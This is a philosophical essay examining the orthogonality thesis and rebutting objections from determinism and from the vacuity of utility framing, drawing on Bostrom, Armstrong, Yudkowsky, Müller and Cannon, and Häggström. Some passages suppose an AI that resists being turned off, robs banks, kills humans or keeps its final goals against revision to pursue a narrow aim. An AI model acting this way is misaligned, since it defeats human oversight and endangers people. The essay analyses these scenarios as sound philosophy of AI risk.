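# The Orthogonality Thesis and the Objections from Determinism and from Frameworks That Explain Everything

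## What the orthogonality thesis says and what determinism means

The orthogonality thesis is a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence that an agent's intelligence does not settle what its goals are. An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring something about, such as a person, an animal or a computer program. According to the thesis, an agent could be extremely intelligent and still want almost anything, including things that strike people as pointless. The usual wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He explains that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal".

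The thesis matters to people who worry about advanced AI because it implies that a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human one, need not share the values people associate with wisdom, such as curiosity, benevolence or humility. Bostrom warns that designers might manage to build one with these values, but might equally build one whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Later usage has stayed close to this. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes the thesis as the claim that intelligence and final goals have no intrinsic relationship, so training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare, or about anything else in particular.

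"Orthogonal" is a word from geometry and means "at right angles". Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence along one axis and motivation along the other, where each point stands for an agent with that much intelligence and that goal. One of his examples is an AI whose sole fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Suppose this agent sits low on the intelligence axis. It picks up grains one at a time, loses its place when the tide comes in and starts again. Now move it a long way up the axis and hold the goal still. It surveys the beach, samples the sand for grain size, designs machines to do the counting and works out how to pay for them, all for the sake of the same count. Or hold the intelligence still and swap the goal for the decimals of pi, and the same planning skill goes into computer hardware. (The picture is a little loose, since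 goals do not run from low to high as levels of intelligence do, but nothing in the thesis depends on their order.)

If the sand counter seems absurd, Bostrom thinks this is partly because people judge it by the human minds they know. Hannah Arendt, the political theorist, and Benny Hill, the slapstick comedian, look like opposites, but their brains had nearly the same architecture, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds.

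### Intelligence, final goals and utility

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at "prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", whatever the ends are. This does not include good judgement about which ends are worth pursuing, though the everyday sense of the word often includes some. A reader who assumes the everyday sense will find the thesis false almost by definition, because devotion to counting sand would be enough to make a creature unintelligent.

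Bostrom illustrates the difference between the two senses with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose great suffering next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. Parfit argues that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but notes that the man could still be excellent at planning, for example at efficiently booking all his dental surgery for Tuesdays. Bostrom argues similarly that even if there are objective moral facts, and even if they motivate everyone who fully grasps them, an agent could excel at means-ends reasoning and lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

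A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. Few people have a drive to fill out their tax return, as Bostrom remarks, but they file it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of things they do care about. The thesis covers only final goals, because instrumental goals depend on intelligence and circumstances. The sand counter, for example, will want a sieve only once it can work out how a sieve would help it count.

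Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, represents preferences with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes the agent prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through the case of someone who is about to take a long walk and has to decide whether to bring an umbrella. The expected utility of an act A is

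EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where U(o) is the utility of an outcome o and P_A(o) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does A. In words: multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the act with the highest total. The chance of rain is 60%. The encyclopedia runs the sum with two sets of utilities, which one can think of as belonging to two walkers.

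| | First walker | Second walker |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of staying dry but carrying an umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Utility of getting wet | 0 | 2 |
| Utility of staying dry with free hands | 10 | 8 |
| Expected utility of taking the umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Expected utility of leaving it at home | 4 | 4.4 |

For the first walker, leaving the umbrella at home comes to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than the 5 she is sure of if she takes it, so she takes it. For the second, leaving it comes to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, which is more than the 4 from taking it, so the second walker leaves it at home. They choose differently because the second minds the rain less, even though they agree about the weather, make no mistakes in the arithmetic, and rank the three outcomes in the same order.

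The thesis takes this separation and extends it to agents of any ability. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) traces the link: classical decision theory already treats what an agent knows and what it values as independent variables. (The paper is critical of the thesis, and argues that in evolved creatures intelligence comes loaded with values from the start.)

Expected utility theory does not specify what utilities an agent must assign to outcomes. For example, it does not require an agent to give chocolate ice cream a higher utility than vanilla, as the online entry *utility function* points out. The agent does not have to represent any numbers, either. Suppose it chooses among various chances of getting ice cream as though chocolate were worth 8, vanilla 5 and no ice cream 0. A value of 8.1 for chocolate might fit the same choices just as well, and the agent may represent neither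 figure.

### The limits Bostrom sets

The thesis includes the words "more or less" because Bostrom places some weak constraints on which points on the graph stand for logically possible agents. A very unintelligent system may be unable to have very complex motivations, because these take up memory. An agent may also need to use a goal in making decisions to count as having it, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. A line of text in a file that the agent never uses to make decisions would hardly count as a goal. Finally, an intelligent mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

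The constraints on memory and integration mainly rule out agents with elaborate goals and very low intelligence. The constraint on self-modification affects how long an agent would keep the same combination of intelligence and goals. None of these constraints rules out a brilliant agent with a simple and silly goal, which is the case people find hardest to accept.

Bostrom adds in a footnote that although almost any combination of goal and intelligence may be logically possible, it may not be easy to produce. Even engineers who knew how to build a superintelligent agent might struggle to give it a chosen goal, whether arbitrary or respectful of human beings. The thesis therefore doesn't predict which agents people will build. Bostrom also thinks that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to make than one with human-like values, but this is a separate claim. Eliezer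 Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, also reads the thesis as a claim about the whole space of possible designs, namely that at least one possible agent has the goal in question. He distinguishes this from a stronger version, in which pursuing a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

In the phrase "freely vary", "freely" means that the value of one quantity places no limit on the value of the other, just as a radio can play any station at any volume. The word does not refer to free will, though it could suggest that next to a discussion of determinism. Bostrom is comparing different possible agents, not describing a single agent that changes its goals at will. Later in the same paper, he argues that an agent usually has reason to keep its final goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if it continues to have them.

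### Determinism and the grades of possibility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines determinism roughly as the claim that, given the way things are at one time, the laws of nature fix how things go from then on. "The way things are" has to cover the whole world. For example, suppose a woman stays outdoors a little longer because a bright star has caught her eye. The state of the solar system a month earlier did not fix what she did, because the starlight had not yet reached the solar system.

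Philosophers often define determinism as the claim that a complete description of the world at one time, together with a complete statement of the laws, entails every truth about later times. Steward, in *What is Determinism?*, reports that this has become more or less the standard definition in the literature on free will, though she argues for giving it up. Another version uses possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could have been. If a deterministic world and any other world with the same laws are exactly alike at one moment, they are exactly alike at every later moment.

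Determinism is easy to confuse with predictability and with fatalism. It does not imply that anyone can predict the future, because chaotic systems can follow exact laws and still be impossible to predict in practice. Fatalism holds that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does, whereas under determinism people's choices are among the causes of what happens. Philosophers disagree about whether free will could exist if determinism were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* explains that compatibilists say it could and incompatibilists say it could not. People also disagree about whether the world is in fact deterministic, and in particular about whether quantum mechanics has refuted determinism.

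The last idea needed for the argument is possibility, which has several senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) illustrates this with the word "cannot". Objects cannot travel faster than light because the laws of nature forbid it, while you cannot leave the palace because the doors are locked. Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner give the standard definitions of the two senses that matter here. Something is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic, and physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature.

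Suppose this morning's train to the city reached a top speed of 90 miles an hour, so that speed is actual. A train going 150 miles an hour, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality*, is physically possible, and would be even if no train ever went that fast. A train going faster than light is physically impossible but logically possible, because it can be described without contradiction. A train that is both moving and at rest relative to the same platform at the same instant is logically impossible. Whatever is actual is physically possible, and whatever is physically possible is logically possible, but the reverse is not true in either case. Something is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it from some starting state, which need not be the one our world started from.

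Some philosophers hold that the laws of nature could not have been different, which would make it metaphysically impossible for a train to outrun light. This view does not affect the definition of logical possibility, which is the kind of possibility Bostrom names in his account of the graph.

### The two objections

The objection from determinism assumes that the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at some early time fix everything that happens later. If so, they also fix which agents ever exist and what each one wants. So if no brilliant agent ever wants to count grains of sand, none could have. The only really possible combinations of intelligence and motivation would then be the ones that occur, and the other points on Bostrom's graph would not represent possible agents.

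The other objection concerns the framework behind the thesis, which describes an agent as intelligence in the service of goals. Grace (2021) reports the AI researcher Rohin Shah's observation that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a creature that only twitches on the ground can have a utility function that gives a 1 to whatever it does. The objector concludes that the framework is vacuous (it gives no information) because it fits every possible behaviour, and that a thesis about how intelligence and goals combine is therefore vacuous too.

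## Which version of the thesis an objection must defeat

People who argue about the orthogonality thesis often have different claims in mind, and an objection that defeats one may leave the others standing. The table lists four of these claims, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | For nearly every pairing of a final goal with a level of intelligence, an agent with that pairing is logically possible. | A contradiction in the description of the agent, for a large share of the pairings |
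| Physical | The laws of nature allow such agents, from some starting state. | A law of nature that rules out a large share of them from every starting state |
| Strong | Making an agent that pursues a goal for its own sake is no harder than the goal itself requires. | Evidence that agents with certain goals have to be more complicated, less efficient or less intelligent, even though the goals are easy to achieve |
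| Statistical | Among the systems people actually build, intelligence and goals are statistically independent. | A reliable correlation between how intelligent the systems are and what they want |

To refute the logical version, an objector would have to show that a highly intelligent agent that only wants to count sand is incoherent, like a married bachelor, and that many other agents are too, because "more or less any" allows for some exceptions. Against the physical version, the objector could grant that the sand counter is coherent but argue that it is physically impossible. The strong form would be in doubt if engineers could build sand counters, but these always turned out slower or less intelligent than machines that count sand for some further reason. The statistical version would fail if a survey of working AI systems found that the most intelligent ones cared about sand less often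 than the rest.

The statistical version doesn't entail the others. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, illustrate the thesis with chess computers, which differ in ability but all have the same goal. Because the goal never varies, it is statistically independent of ability. But the computers don't show that other goals are possible. Conversely, brilliant agents with strange goals could be possible, and even easy to make, in a world where nobody makes them.

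### Which version Bostrom asserts

Bostrom asserts the logical version, since all but a few points on his graph stand for logically possible agents. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) objects that memory and processing capacity strongly limit which goals an agent can have. This may well be true of unintelligent agents, but it does not affect highly intelligent ones with simple goals.

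Bostrom does not assert the statistical version of the thesis, and one of his own constraints counts against it. If very unintelligent systems lack the memory for complicated goals, then complicated goals will be more common among intelligent systems, so intelligence and goals will be correlated. Bostrom also suggests ways to predict what a superintelligence will want. If its designers are competent, we can predict its goal by finding out what goal they mean to give it. If they make it by copying a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives, though he warns that the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. These predictions rely on things other than the agent's intelligence, so they are compatible with statistical independence, but they suggest that he does not think superintelligent agents get their goals at random.

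His claim about physical possibility is less clear, since "in principle" could refer to logical or physical possibility. But his warning that designers might build a superintelligence that only wants to calculate pi requires some agents of this kind to be physically possible. Showing that no physical system could be both superintelligent and indifferent to people would not refute the logical version of the thesis, but it would remove most of the reason to worry about it.

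### Bostrom's argument and the appeal to Hume

Bostrom's main argument is that intelligence, in his sense, means searching for good plans, and an agent can do that for any goal. In the same way, a route planner will find the quickest way to a hospital or to a casino.

A very intelligent agent will learn a great deal, and some of what it learns might change its goals as well as its plans. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot change what an agent wants. Someone who believes that it is raining will take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. If Hume was right, the sand counter could learn everything there is to know without acquiring a new final goal.

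Many philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom gives three ways in which the thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate people by themselves. Suppose that anyone who believes that suffering is bad has some motivation to prevent it. The sand counter might have this belief, but its desire to count sand might always override the motivation to prevent suffering. Or it might be extremely intelligent and never form the belief. Or its mind might be so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a belief or a desire, and then a theory about how human beliefs produce desires would not apply.

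These replies show what an opponent would have to rule out, but Bostrom does not show that any of them describes a real possibility. An opponent could argue that beliefs about suffering always outweigh other desires in a mind that fully understands them, or that any very intelligent mind must form such beliefs. The reply about alien minds is the least helpful because it works only if someone could build such a mind to pursue any given goal, which is very close to what the thesis asserts.

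### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, tries to extend the thesis from agents that are possible in theory to agents that people could build. He first admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals too unwieldy to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe or one that the agent would need twenty years to check. Because it is easy to make an agent less intelligent, he only has to show that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any of the remaining goals.

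Armstrong starts with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that gets as much reward as possible, whatever the reward is for. One can turn any measurable goal into a reward signal, for example by giving a point for each grain of sand counted, and AIXI will then pursue it better than any other agent would (up to a technical constant). No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong adds a thought experiment in which a being with AIXI's impossible resources wants to achieve some goal G and designs a machine to achieve it in our world. Although the designer could not exist, its machine would obey our laws of physics, so he argues that an efficient agent with goal G could exist.

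According to Armstrong, anyone who denies the thesis has to say that for some goal G:

- No efficient real-world algorithm could have goal G.
- A being that wanted G, and had unlimited intelligence, time and resources, would fail to design one.
- A human society that badly wanted to design one would fail, even with a million years and a thorough knowledge of AI.
- A well-resourced human society that badly wanted to achieve G itself could not do it.
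- No alien society could do these things either.
- No course of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, would produce a highly efficient agent with goal G.
- No evolutionary or environmental pressure would produce one.

Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong. But they are not seven separate arguments, because, as he acknowledges, the later ones follow from the first. The imaginary designer also shows less than it seems to, because it would build the best machine for achieving G that physics allows, however good or bad that machine was. If agents that wanted G had to be clumsy for some reason, the designer would build the least clumsy one. I find the claim about human society the most persuasive, since we have seen societies pursue all sorts of projects. But the members might pursue G only for a promised reward, which would make G an instrumental goal.

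AIXI is a less neutral starting point than it looks. Yudkowsky points out that a computable relative of AIXI can only have goals about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and that it would be hard to give it a goal that depends on whether there are diamonds in the world. He doesn't think this harms the thesis, which requires only one suitable design. *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* (Bennett, 2025) makes a more general objection. AIXI's performance depends on the abstract computer that interprets its programs, and changing this computer can make AIXI do as well or as badly as one likes. Bennett treats the computer as a kind of body and argues that every body favours some goals over others, so intelligence and goals are not independent. This is a good reason not to assume that intelligence serves every goal equally well. It is a weaker objection to the logical version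 of the thesis, because Bennett also holds that any policy can be optimal in the right body, so there may be a body in which counting sand is optimal.

The next step concerns AI that can do any task at least as well as an average person. In some designs the utility function is a separate part, and an engineer could simply replace it with another. Many designs, such as neural networks, have no such part, so Armstrong looks for arguments that would cover them too. Human beings already have a huge range of goals, as saints and serial killers show, and an AI that copied a person's mind would have that person's goals. To go beyond human goals, Armstrong imagines someone holding a gun to your head. You would work hard at whatever the gunman wanted, and you would be no less intelligent than before. He then imagines a machine with two components in these roles. A simple component checks whether the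 machine is making progress towards G and threatens to erase the rest if it isn't, while an intelligent component wants above all to survive.

On Armstrong's informal test, an agent has a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting positions. The machine as a whole would pass that test for G, even though its intelligent component has survival as its only goal. Someone who wants a stricter test may doubt that G is really the machine's final goal, and will find the example less convincing.

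Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable when applied to superhuman AI, because the process that produces a superintelligence might be able to reach only some goals. This could happen in two ways. Under what he calls convergence, every superintelligence that humans design would end up with one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness is the weaker claim that none of them could have goals from certain large categories.

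Convergence would be strange, because someone who wanted G, could build a superintelligence and knew that its goals tended to drift would try to stop the drift, and would have to fail every time. It is also unclear why design mistakes would narrow the range of goals rather than widen it. Armstrong quotes an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He concedes that these points are weaker against incompleteness, which alone would contradict the thesis for the superintelligences people could build.

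He has another argument that applies to both. An oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. If people connected an oracle to a human-level AI with goal G, that AI could ask what each of its options would lead to and pick the one that best achieves G. The pair would then act as a superintelligence with goal G. Someone who denies the thesis therefore has to deny that people could build an oracle, even though any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions.

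Armstrong says that his results do not "prove" the thesis for agents that people could build. For those agents, he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains goals extremely little. His earlier online draft, *General purpose intelligence*, made the stronger claim that if people could build human-level AIs at all, they could give them more or less any final goal. His arguments make the physical version plausible, but they offer less support for the strong form, because a machine made of an AI and an internal gunman might waste a lot of effort that a simpler machine with a different goal would save.

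### Making paperclips for pay

Yudkowsky argues for the strong form more directly. Suppose aliens offered people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they made. People would have no special trouble estimating how many paperclips a plan would produce and looking for plans that produced more. They would remember to eat, because starving people make few paperclips. How many paperclips a plan would produce is a factual question, and the answer is the same whether or not anyone is paying. So it should be possible to build a mind that works out the answers and acts on them because it wants paperclips.

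Suppose a rule scores outcomes. According to the strong form of the thesis, whatever score you could reach if someone paid you enough, an agent that wanted high scores for their own sake could do at least as well. The thesis doesn't cover goals that no one could achieve even if paid, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

The argument assumes that wanting paperclips for their own sake wouldn't interfere with a mind's thinking. But a mind that wanted only paperclips, unlike one that made them for money, might need a blind spot to keep it from noticing how pointless they are, and the blind spot might make it worse at other things. Yudkowsky accepts that the strong form would then be false. It would also be false if minds found it especially difficult to keep wanting paperclips as they improved themselves. He intends the thesis to be true in practice, not merely by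 definition.

Yudkowsky also gives a simpler argument from the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so the claim that at least one of them wants paperclips has that many chances to be true. But the claim that at least one of them is brilliant and believes that 2 + 2 = 5 has just as many chances. He discusses this problem and grants that, to a sceptic, the argument would support only a very weak version of the thesis. In the comments on his article, one reader compares it to arguing that some integer must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many integers, though none of the infinitely many integers does.

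The argument about pay holds up better against this comparison. A paperclip maker that believed 2 + 2 = 5 would order the wrong amount of wire, but it is much harder to name a mistake that a paperclip maker would make just because it wanted paperclips.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubts in the same comments that anyone should be 99% confident of the thesis. Yudkowsky proposes judging it by whether a paperclip maximiser could be about 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as technologically sophisticated. Christiano would not be 99% sure even if the efficiency figure were 50%, though he would then call the thesis "very likely". He thinks the only robust argument for it is about agents with unlimited computing power, and that this argument does not show anything about efficiency. Keeping a mind's goals separate from the rest of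 its thinking might, for instance, reduce its efficiency. The failure of the strong form would not necessarily be good news, because Christiano thinks human values would then be more likely than paperclips to be among the goals that a powerful AI could not have.

### From possible to likely

Another complaint in those comments is that people defend a true but useless form of the thesis and then rely on a useful but implausible one, perhaps without noticing the switch. Other critics of the case for AI risk have made the same charge at greater length. They say that writers argue that almost any goal could go with high intelligence, and then conclude that a superintelligence is likely to be hostile or indifferent to people. Some of these writers go further and reason that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival, and that intelligence does not make these goals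 more likely, so a superintelligence will almost certainly have a goal that is incompatible with it.

This last argument would work if engineers picked a goal at random from all the possible ones, but they don't. Most of the note sequences a piano can play are noise, but that doesn't make noise likely at a recital. To infer what is likely from what is possible, one needs a further premise about how people make AI systems and how well they control the result.

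The charge is only partly fair as a criticism of Bostrom and Armstrong. Armstrong expects a specific team with specific goals in mind to build the first advanced AIs, and he tells designers that the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence is not enough to guarantee good goals. But his phrase "extremely little constraint" could easily suggest that every goal is about equally likely. The name of the thesis can add to this impression, since people often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

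A claim about possibility can still be useful. Some people are confident that a superintelligence would be kind just because it would be intelligent, and they are wrong if even the physical version is true. Yudkowsky values the thesis because it supports two conclusions: people can build a nice AI, and they can also fail to, in which case the AI will not decide to be nice on its own. Neither conclusion includes an estimate of how likely failure is.

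### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon have a different complaint about how people use the thesis. They reconstruct the usual argument that AI could cause human extinction from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both premises are true when read charitably, but that "intelligence" then means something different in each. A machine that could escape human control would need general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is what Bostrom means by "intelligence".

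Suppose "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes for ethical reasons, and it would be strange if a mind that surpassed people in nearly everything could not. The orthogonality thesis would therefore need new arguments. Now suppose "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout. Programs that play Go better than any human have a great deal of it within the game, but they are harmless because they have no knowledge of the world outside it. To become dangerous, such a program would have to reason about that world and realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can do this wouldn't also consider whether winning at Go is worth it.

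Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. People who worry about AI risk suppose that it could decide to rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or to kill all humans to improve its chances. Yet these people apparently suppose that it could never conclude that "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". The line between these thoughts seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon.

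Another of their examples contrasts a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out orders, with a general, who decides which battles matter and may give one up to win the war. But the general is still choosing means to an end, because she still wants to win the war. To show that intelligence leads agents to revise their final goals, they would need a general who decides, on reflection, that she no longer wants to win.

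Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, and thinks it might sometimes do so, but he expects it would rarely change them. For example, a paperclip maximiser might wonder whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Because it has not yet changed its goal, it would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it wouldn't switch.

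There are exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its final goal, and promise to make 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then change its final goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

Häggström answers the claim that the Go player cannot have certain thoughts by distinguishing being able to consider whether something is true from being able to conclude that it is. A superintelligence could consider anything that people can, but it would be less likely than people are to reach false conclusions, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. The statement that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, is false if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go. If it means more suffering and less pleasure in the world, the Go player may well agree that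 the statement is true and carry on anyway, because it cares about Go.

This answers the complaint that the line is arbitrary, provided that there is no standard of value that would motivate the machine whatever its goal was. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maximiser couldn't look beyond its narrow view and see that another goal was better. Häggström answered that an AI that did so would never really have had paperclips as its final goal. He now concedes that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal of that kind, which is part of what he is trying to defend.

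Müller and Cannon accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence, so they are not objecting to it as Bostrom states it. If they are right, the thesis could be true and still fail to show that AI is dangerous.

### Moral facts that motivate by themselves

Some objections do contradict the thesis if their premises hold. The best known starts from morality and, according to Häggström, requires three premises: there are objective moral facts, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them is compelled to act on them. If all three are true, and one of the moral facts is that killing people to make paperclips is wrong, then any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn this and, once it had, would not kill people to make paperclips.

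If the premises hold for every possible agent, and intelligent agents cannot avoid learning the moral facts, then no intelligent agent could keep a seriously immoral goal. This would contradict even the logical version of the thesis, because there are far too many immoral goals to count as the exceptions that "more or less" allows. The objection would defeat the logical version because it connects intelligence itself with what an agent wants.

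All three premises are controversial. The last is also much stronger than what philosophers usually mean by moral internalism. As Yudkowsky explains, the usual view is roughly that when people call something right, part of what they mean is that they are motivated to do it. A paperclip maximiser is not a counterexample to this view, because it might never sincerely call anything right.

Bostrom replies that an excellent planner might be unable to grasp moral facts, which challenges the link between intelligence and moral knowledge. One might object that an agent with plans for people must understand their morality to predict them, but it could predict their moral behaviour without sharing their morality. An atheist historian may know exactly what a medieval monk would do on a feast day without wanting to do the same.

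Häggström notes that there are also intermediate possibilities, an idea he credits to Armstrong. If superintelligent agents do revise their final goals, they might eventually settle on one of several stable goals. There would be more of these than the one goal an objective morality might prescribe, but far fewer than the thesis allows. Engineers would then have some choice about which goal a superintelligence ended up with. An objector who took this view would have to show which goals are unstable and that there are enough of them to matter.

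## Whether determinism rules out combinations that never occur

If the objection from determinism worked, it would refute the orthogonality thesis without anyone having to study a single mind or machine. Its steps are:

1. The laws of nature and the complete state of the world at some early time fix everything that happens later.
2. What happens includes only certain agents with certain motivations. Suppose, for example, that no highly intelligent agent ever wants only to count sand.
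3. Therefore no highly intelligent agent could have wanted only to count sand.
4. The same goes for every other combination that never occurs, so intelligence and final goals cannot vary freely.

The idea behind this is much older than AI. In 1884, the philosopher William James wrote that possibilities nobody realises "are, for determinism, pure illusions" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). James was discussing human choice, but his remark is general enough to cover the sand counter.

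Even if determinism is true and no brilliant sand counter ever exists, it does not follow that one could never exist.

### Where the argument goes wrong

Swartz (1993), in *'The' Modal Fallacy*, gives an everyday example of the same mistake. His brother Paul has two sons, and if Paul has two sons, then he has to have at least one. Only the connection is necessary, because nobody can have two sons without having at least one. The mistake is to conclude that Paul has to have a son, when he could have had no children. The wording is misleading because English puts "has to" in the second half of the sentence, as though having a son were itself necessary.

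The objection from determinism has the same form. Let H be a complete and true description of the world at some time in the distant past, L a complete statement of the laws, and P any other truth, such as that no brilliant agent ever wants only to count sand. The symbol □ means "it is logically necessary that", and ⊃ means "if … then". The argument is then

□((H & L) ⊃ P)

H & L

Therefore, □P

The top line states the determinist claim that, necessarily, if the past and the laws are as H and L describe, then P is true. The next line adds that the past and the laws are in fact that way. These two lines imply that P is true, but not that P is necessary. To show that P is necessary, the second line would have to be □(H & L), which means that the past and the laws had to be as they are. Determinism does not include this claim.

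The objector may answer that they meant the sand counter is physically impossible, not logically impossible. L is then physically necessary, because whatever is physically possible must be consistent with the laws. But H is not, because the laws may allow other starting states. To reach the conclusion, the objector still needs the claim that the early state of the world could not have been different.

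Physics gives little support to that claim. Esfeld (2019), in *Why determinism in physics has no implications for free will*, explains that physicists usually frame a law to cover any arrangement of matter one might put in as the initial condition. For each arrangement, the law fixes how the universe would develop from it. Newton's law of gravitation, for instance, applies to a solar system with two suns as well as to ours. A deterministic law therefore covers many histories that never happen. Whether any of them contains a brilliant sand counter depends on the law's specific content, not just on its being deterministic. Armstrong's arguments about what people could build are relevant to that question.

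### Two ways to repair the argument

An objector might say that this makes determinism sound too weak, because if laws force things to happen, they also force the sand counter's absence. Steward's proposal to define determinism by natural necessity, instead of by what descriptions of the world entail, might seem to support this objection. Esfeld argues instead that determinism concerns only which statements entail which others. In classical mechanics, he notes, the present state and the laws fix the past just as they fix the future, but nobody thinks that the laws act backwards from the present to bring the past about. He goes on to argue that laws merely summarise how things move.

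The reply to the objector does not depend on who is right about this. Even if laws do force later states to follow earlier ones, they leave open what the earliest state could have been. In a row of dominoes, the fall of the first makes the last one fall, but the last would still be standing if nobody had pushed the first.

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who thinks free will and determinism are incompatible, reasons more carefully from the past and the laws to a conclusion about the present. He argues that nobody has any choice about the laws or about what the world was like before there were people, so if these together entail P, nobody has any choice about P either. This argument does not commit the fallacy, because it starts from the premise that the past and the laws are beyond anyone's choice and tries to show that P is therefore beyond anyone's choice too.

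The consequence argument relies on a rule: if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about whether q is true if p is, then nobody has a choice about q. Van Inwagen has since conceded that the rule is invalid, because of cases like this one. Suppose that nobody tosses a fair coin, though someone could have. The coin doesn't land heads, and nobody had a choice about that, since nobody can make a fair coin land heads. The same is true of tails. The rule then implies that nobody had a choice about whether the coin landed neither heads nor tails, which is false because someone could have tossed it.

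Even if some other rule supported the inference, the conclusion would be that nobody has any choice about whether a brilliant sand counter exists. That is a claim about people's powers, whereas the thesis claims only that every combination of intelligence and goal is possible. The encyclopedia notes that one can accept van Inwagen's premises and still hold that the laws and the distant past could have been different.

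### A world with four kinds of agent

A very small world, with one agent and time that passes in steps, makes it easier to see what does restrict goals. The agent has either high or low intelligence and either goal A or goal B, so there are four possible starting states. The table gives four laws this world might have.

| Law | Deterministic? | Pairs that can occur after the first step |
|---|---|---|
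| Nothing ever changes. | Yes | All four |
| If the agent is highly intelligent, its goal is A from the next step on. Nothing else changes. | Yes | All except high intelligence with goal B |
| At every step, one coin toss sets the agent's intelligence and another sets its goal. | No | All four |
| At every step, a coin toss sets the agent's intelligence. If it comes out high, the goal becomes A. Otherwise the goal stays the same. | No | All except high intelligence with goal B |

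If the law is that nothing changes, a world that starts with an agent of low intelligence and goal A will contain only that combination throughout its history. But the same law would have preserved any of the other three combinations if the world had started with it. All four are therefore physically possible, and intelligence and goals vary freely in this world, although each possible history contains only one combination.

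The law that gives every highly intelligent agent goal A is also deterministic, and under that law the thesis fails. If the world starts with a highly intelligent agent that has goal B, the agent loses that goal after one step and never regains it. An agent that loses its goal as soon as it can act on it does not support the thesis, even if high intelligence and goal B are possible together for that one step.

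(This law allows two different pasts to lead to the same present, because a highly intelligent agent with goal A may or may not have started with B. Some philosophers define determinism so that the present has to fix the past as well. A law could meet that stricter definition too, for example by leaving a mark that records how long ago the agent changed its goal.)

The same results hold when the laws involve chance. Under one of the two laws with coin tosses, all four pairs keep occurring, and under the other, no highly intelligent agent has goal B after the first step, however the coins land. Determinism is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for ruling out a combination. Esfeld makes a similar point about free will. If people cannot influence the early state of the universe or its deterministic laws, they cannot influence the probabilities in a chancy law either, so anyone who thinks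 universal laws threaten free will should be equally worried by both kinds.

To refute the physical version of the thesis, the objector would have to find something in the actual laws that works like the rule about goal A. That would be a discovery about how intelligence affects motivation, and it would refute the thesis whether or not determinism is true.

### Orange cars and unbuilt bridges

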